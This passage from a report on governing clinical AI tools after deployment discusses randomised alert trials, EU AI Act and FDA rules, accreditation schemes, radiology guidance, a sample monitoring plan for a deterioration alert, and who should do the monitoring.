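The strongest recent evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a trial that randomised hospital units. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial tested an early warning system based on nurses' documentation in 74 units at two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. If the trial had randomised patients instead of units, nurses who received alerts about some patients on a ward might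 have watched all of them more closely.

Not all AI alerts have had results this good. The randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda found no clear reduction in treatment failure. A trial of one system also can't establish that another works. The system with the better results used nurses' notes as its input, so if nurses came to rely on its score and wrote less, the model could lose some of the information that made it useful.

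Where randomisation isn't possible, silent alerts can at least identify similar patients in both groups. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units, in which the software generated alerts for both groups but sent them to staff for only one. This guards against the dilution that could have affected the RWJBarnabas figures, but the units could still have differed in other ways.

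| Comparison | What could explain a difference in outcomes |
|---|---|
| Same hospitals before and after launch | The model, the response team, training, or anything else that changed |
| Live and silent alerts on different wards, without randomisation | The alert and the response, or existing differences between wards |
| Patients just above and below the threshold | The alert and the response, for patients near the threshold |
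| Wards randomised to the whole programme or usual care | The programme as a whole |
| Wards with the same response team, randomised to different alerts | The model, when paired with that team |

A model's benefit depends on who responds to it, so no fixed share of the combined benefit can be credited to the model. Suppose mortality is 10 per 1,000 patients with neither a model nor a response team, 9 with the model alone, 8 with the team alone and 6 with both. Adding the model prevents one death per 1,000 patients on wards without a team and two on wards with one.

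A hospital that already has a team could keep it on every ward and randomise whether a learned model or a simple score such as NEWS triggers a call to it. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of three commercial AI scores, including the EDI, with that of three simple ones on past data from seven Yale New Haven hospitals. Comparing scores on past data is cheaper than running a randomised trial, but if staff could see one score and acted on it, outcome feedback would distort that score's results.

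The trial would have to be large. Detecting a fall in mortality from 8 to 6 per 1,000 with 80% power takes about 27,000 patients in each group, if their outcomes are independent. Patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so researchers multiply that number by

1 + (patients per ward − 1) × (correlation between patients on the same ward).

With 800 patients per ward and a within-ward correlation of only 0.001, each group would need nearly 50,000 patients. Several health systems would have to take part, or one would have to run the trial for years without changing the model.

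## Who has to monitor, and what should follow a finding?

All these methods need someone with the time, data and authority to use them. European law gives monitoring duties to both the companies that supply AI tools and the hospitals that use them, but most of the duties specific to AI do not yet apply as of late 2026. The US has a new, voluntary certification scheme for hospitals.

### The EU AI Act

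The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Usually the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. *Article 72*, the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must follow a written plan and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

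The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign competent people to oversee the tool and to monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the hospital has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and promptly tell the supplier and the authorities.

Neither article mentions conflicts of objectives. The provider writes the instructions, so a hospital that follows them may check only what the provider thought to include. However, the duty to suspend applies even when a tool works as intended, so it could cover a score that keeps extra care from sicker patients. It probably wouldn't cover an assistant that repeatedly recommends chemotherapy to people who would rather be comfortable at home, because each recommendation is medically defensible.

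Hospitals must also keep the logs they control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for some of the checks described earlier, such as confirming a fall in PPV from a small number of reviews each month.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of uses that includes prioritising emergency calls. The postponement covers Article 26. Article 72 is in a chapter that was not postponed, but it can have little effect before those dates because the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed too. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring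 plans.

A tool already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore install a locked model in 2027 and use it for years without these duties, even if the hospital's patients and staffing change.

Medical device law still applies in the meantime. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) lists post-market surveillance among the matters that medical device law already covers. AI medical devices will have to meet both sets of rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, although providers can combine the two monitoring plans.

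A hospital can also become a provider. Khan and Saeed explain that anyone who gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose takes on a provider's obligations. A European hospital that built its own assistant for treatment advice might have to do both jobs. They also warn that the company behind the underlying model may retrain it, which could change the assistant's clinical behaviour without any action by the hospital. The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of such changes.

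### FDA policy

The FDA's guidance of January 2026 is mainly about which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Under US law, software falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
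- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently.

The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few ordinary measurements, but it will continue to regulate a similar tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, a ward deterioration alert is probably a device.

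The guidance is not binding and does not set out how to monitor software in use. It does touch on conflicts of objectives where it describes what software should contain. One of its examples is a tool that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment and takes account of patients' preferences. The FDA also expects the medical information behind a recommendation to be reliable and "not omitting material information". Practice Fusion's pain alert, which left out the CDC's advice on opioids, would probably have failed that test, but the FDA does not ask anyone in the guidance to repeat it after launch.

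The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans for planned updates, an approach it formalised in December 2024. When a manufacturer first applies for authorisation, it describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they might affect safety and effectiveness. Khan and Saeed cite a study of AI devices authorised in 2024 that found limited uptake of these plans. The plans could help control drift, but they don't ensure that an update suits its users. A manufacturer could retrain a sepsis model within its plan and pass every accuracy test without asking nurses whether they accept the new number of false alarms.

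### The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, one of the largest accreditors of US hospitals, issued AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include several large health systems. Its seven elements include ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* noted that the guidance gave few specifics on how to carry out the elements, and CHAI wanted each organisation to interpret the recommendations flexibly.

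More detail followed in 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a set of CHAI playbooks and a Joint Commission certificate for hospitals that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring processes. The certificate shows that a hospital has a monitoring process, but the hospital might still use that process only to track accuracy and never ask whether a tool predicts the right thing.

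### The Royal College of Radiologists

The most practical of these documents is the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), written for UK radiology and oncology departments. It advises each department to name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. UK regulations already require an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other scans using ionising radiation. The inventory must include the current version of each program and the date that version was installed. Without those dates, a department could easily mistake the effect of an update for a change in its patients.

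Departments should then monitor people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether it handles all the relevant scans promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). In one illustration, the rate at which the AI and radiologists disagree about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The department reviews the affected cases and monitors all collapsed-lung findings more closely until it understands the cause. More serious results could lead the department to suspend the tool.

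The guidance also describes a breast screening site that upgraded its mammography software. After the upgrade, the AI's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all studies. Staff traced the problem to changes in contrast and image processing, and a new threshold for the upgraded software brought the rate back to an acceptable level.

This approach comes closer to looking for conflicts than the AI Act does, because it covers staff roles, workflow and the follow-up scans a tool leads to. It also recommends asking users for feedback. But its audits compare the AI's findings with pathology results, patients' outcomes or radiologists' reports, and no step involves asking patients what they wanted. Suppose a tool accurately finds many tiny lung nodules, most of them harmless. The audit would record the extra scans, but not whether patients thought years of follow-up were worthwhile.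 The guidance also excludes language-model tools, where differences over patients' values may be most common.

### What happens in practice

In the review cited by Dolin and colleagues, 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. That figure is an incomplete measure of monitoring, because it leaves out software that doesn't count as a device, and a hospital may monitor a tool whose maker has no plan. Having a plan doesn't guarantee monitoring either, as the Mayo Clinic team found with its palliative care model.

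Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Fang and colleagues report that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring, and that existing monitoring relies mostly on retrospective review of small samples of labelled cases. Both teams are promoting their own methods, so they have some reason to emphasise these shortcomings, but the Mayo team's experience suggests that even well-staffed hospitals struggle with monitoring.

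### Stanford's framework

Stanford Health Care's framework is meant to ensure that monitoring leads to action. For each AI system, Keyes and colleagues recommend a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. Possible actions include modifying or decommissioning the system.

The plan covers three areas. Integrity checks detect downtime, errors and side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT. Performance checks test whether the system remains accurate as medical practice changes. Impact checks, which cover most conflicts of objectives, assess whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Impact is the hardest area to measure, as Stanford's ChatEHR team found when it tried to put a value on better care. If a hospital makes nobody responsible for impact, staff can report every month that a tool is running and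 accurate without anyone having to check whether it helps.

### A sample plan for a deterioration alert

Suppose a hospital's deterioration alert fires 200 times a month. At launch, 30% of alerts were worth a nurse's time, and the nurses said they would accept no less than 20%. Each hospital would need to set its own thresholds, but a plan modeled on Stanford's might look like this.

| Measure | Source | Frequency | Owner | Trigger | Response |
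|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ward patients with a current score | Usage log | Hourly, by software | IT manager on call | Below 95% for two hours | Tell wards to use NEWS, then repair the feed |
| Missing or unfamiliar inputs | Input dashboard | Twice a week | Data scientist | A key input is missing twice as often as at launch | Find the cause and correct the data before considering retraining |
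| Share of alerts worth a nurse's time | Blind review of 20 day and 20 night alerts | Monthly | Lead ward doctor | A CUSUM chart signals a fall to 20% | Meet the nurses within two weeks, then change the threshold or limit repeat alerts |
| Alerts per nurse | Usage log and staff rota | Weekly | Head of nursing | More than three per night shift, two weeks running | Send night alerts to the response team, or raise the threshold |
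| Patients who deteriorated without an alert | Cardiac arrest and intensive care records | Monthly | Head of the response team | Three similar cases in three months | Lower the threshold, or send the cases to the vendor |
| Alerts followed by care the patient had declined | Sample of alerts compared with care plans | Every three months | Palliative care lead and a patient representative | More than 1 in 20, or any case of harm | Show the patient's wishes beside the alert, or change who receives it |
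| Time from first abnormal signs to treatment | Records from wards with and without the alert | Yearly | Chief medical officer | No faster with the alert | Return to silent mode, and withdraw the tool unless a new version does better |

Reviewers judge whether each alert was worth a nurse's time when it fired. They don't count how many patients later deteriorated, because an alert can lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration. The yearly check uses time to treatment because few hospitals have enough patients to measure an effect on deaths. Faster treatment is only a proxy for better care, so the hospital should replace this measure if a large trial provides a better one.

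Owners need the authority to carry out the responses. The IT manager must be able to move the wards to NEWS at three in the morning without waiting for a committee. Changing the threshold, however, favours some people's priorities over others', and the head of nursing and the head of the response team might disagree about it, like the nurse and the safety lead in the earlier example. The plan should therefore make someone senior to both, such as the chief medical officer, responsible for deciding and for recording the reasons.

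### From a new threshold to withdrawal

The response to a conflict should depend on its cause. Changing the alert threshold can correct a poor trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, but it can't fix a model that predicts cost instead of illness. That model needs a new prediction target, which usually only the vendor can provide. If a sponsor has influenced the tool's advice, the hospital should remove the sponsored content and examine the contract. If the advice arrives too late for the ward round, changing when it appears may be enough.

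A hospital can also restrict a tool to the patients it serves well. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example of an AI that moves urgent head scans to the top of a radiologist's list but is approved only for adults. A scan showing a child's brain bleed waits several hours, partly because the radiographer who noticed the bleed assumes the AI will flag it. The department then keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list.

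Returning a tool to silent mode is often the best way to pause it, because the hospital can test a correction before anyone relies on it. But nurses who have used an alert for three years may be out of practice at spotting deterioration without it, so the ward needs a fallback such as NEWS from the first hour of the pause.

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends planning how to remove a system safely if it fails. If nobody can find a way to monitor a system's performance, the paper suggests a "sunset" clause, under which the licence expires after a short period unless the system passes validation again. Hospitals could apply the same idea to tools whose benefit remains uncertain. This would shift the burden of proof from people who want to remove a tool to people who want to keep it.

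### Vendors, hospitals or outsiders?

Vendors can see patterns that no single hospital can. If a fault affects 1 in 5,000 alerts, a hospital with 2,400 alerts a year will see it about once every two years. A vendor with 100 such hospitals could see it 48 times a year. Vendors also know what they trained the model to predict, and they can change the model. Fang and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after launch.

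But a vendor has a commercial interest in favourable results and usually sees little of the care that follows an alert. It is also likely to judge a tool against its own specification, but that specification is what is in dispute when objectives conflict. Practice Fusion monitored its pain alert closely, but it measured the shift in prescribing towards the type of drug its sponsor made.

Hospitals are best placed to find most conflicts because they can read the full record, watch the ward and ask patients what they wanted. They also choose the tool's thresholds, the staff who respond to it and, for a language model, many of its instructions. But a hospital that earns more from fuller notes or earlier discharges has a financial reason not to look closely at the tools that lead to them.

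The other difficulty is staff time. In the sample plan, reviewing 40 alerts at 15 minutes each takes 10 hours a month. Reading 10 records of missed patients might add 5 hours, routine checks 3 hours, and a one-hour meeting of six people 6 hours. The total is 24 hours a month for one tool, not counting the quarterly and yearly checks. With 20 tools, the hospital would need about three full-time staff.

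A small hospital may not have enough data to monitor a tool well, even if it has the staff. If an alert fires only 20 times a month, reviewers could read every alert and still take many months to confirm a fall in PPV. Neighbouring hospitals that use the same version of the tool could pool their reviews. They would also need to report each hospital's results separately, because a threshold that suits one hospital may produce more alerts than another's night staff can handle. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests regional platforms, simple manual audits for hospitals without the software to do more, and lighter monitoring of low-risk tools.

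Outsiders have less of a stake in the result. Academic researchers found the flaw in the algorithm that predicted cost, and federal prosecutors uncovered the sponsorship of the opioid alert. Outsiders can also compare hospitals. In 2025, Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* described CHAI's plan for a national registry where health systems would report each model's performance using the same measures. CHAI also planned to help providers with fewer resources do their own monitoring.

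The registry would depend on hospitals' own reports, and the 11 founding members choosing its measures include large systems such as Kaiser Permanente and the Cleveland Clinic. Measures that are easy to compare across hospitals will tend to be about accuracy, because it is hard to record in a common format how a tool conflicts with one ward's work or one patient's wishes. Independent auditors need access, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion did not give its first overseer adequate access. An auditor who relies on the vendor or the hospital for future contracts also has a stake in the result.

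A sensible division of the work would have vendors watch for faults and drift across all their sites and report every version change. Hospitals would check whether the tool serves their own clinicians and patients. Outside auditors would concentrate on tools that bring in money for the hospital or the vendor, such as note-writing software that affects billing, and would themselves choose which cases to review.
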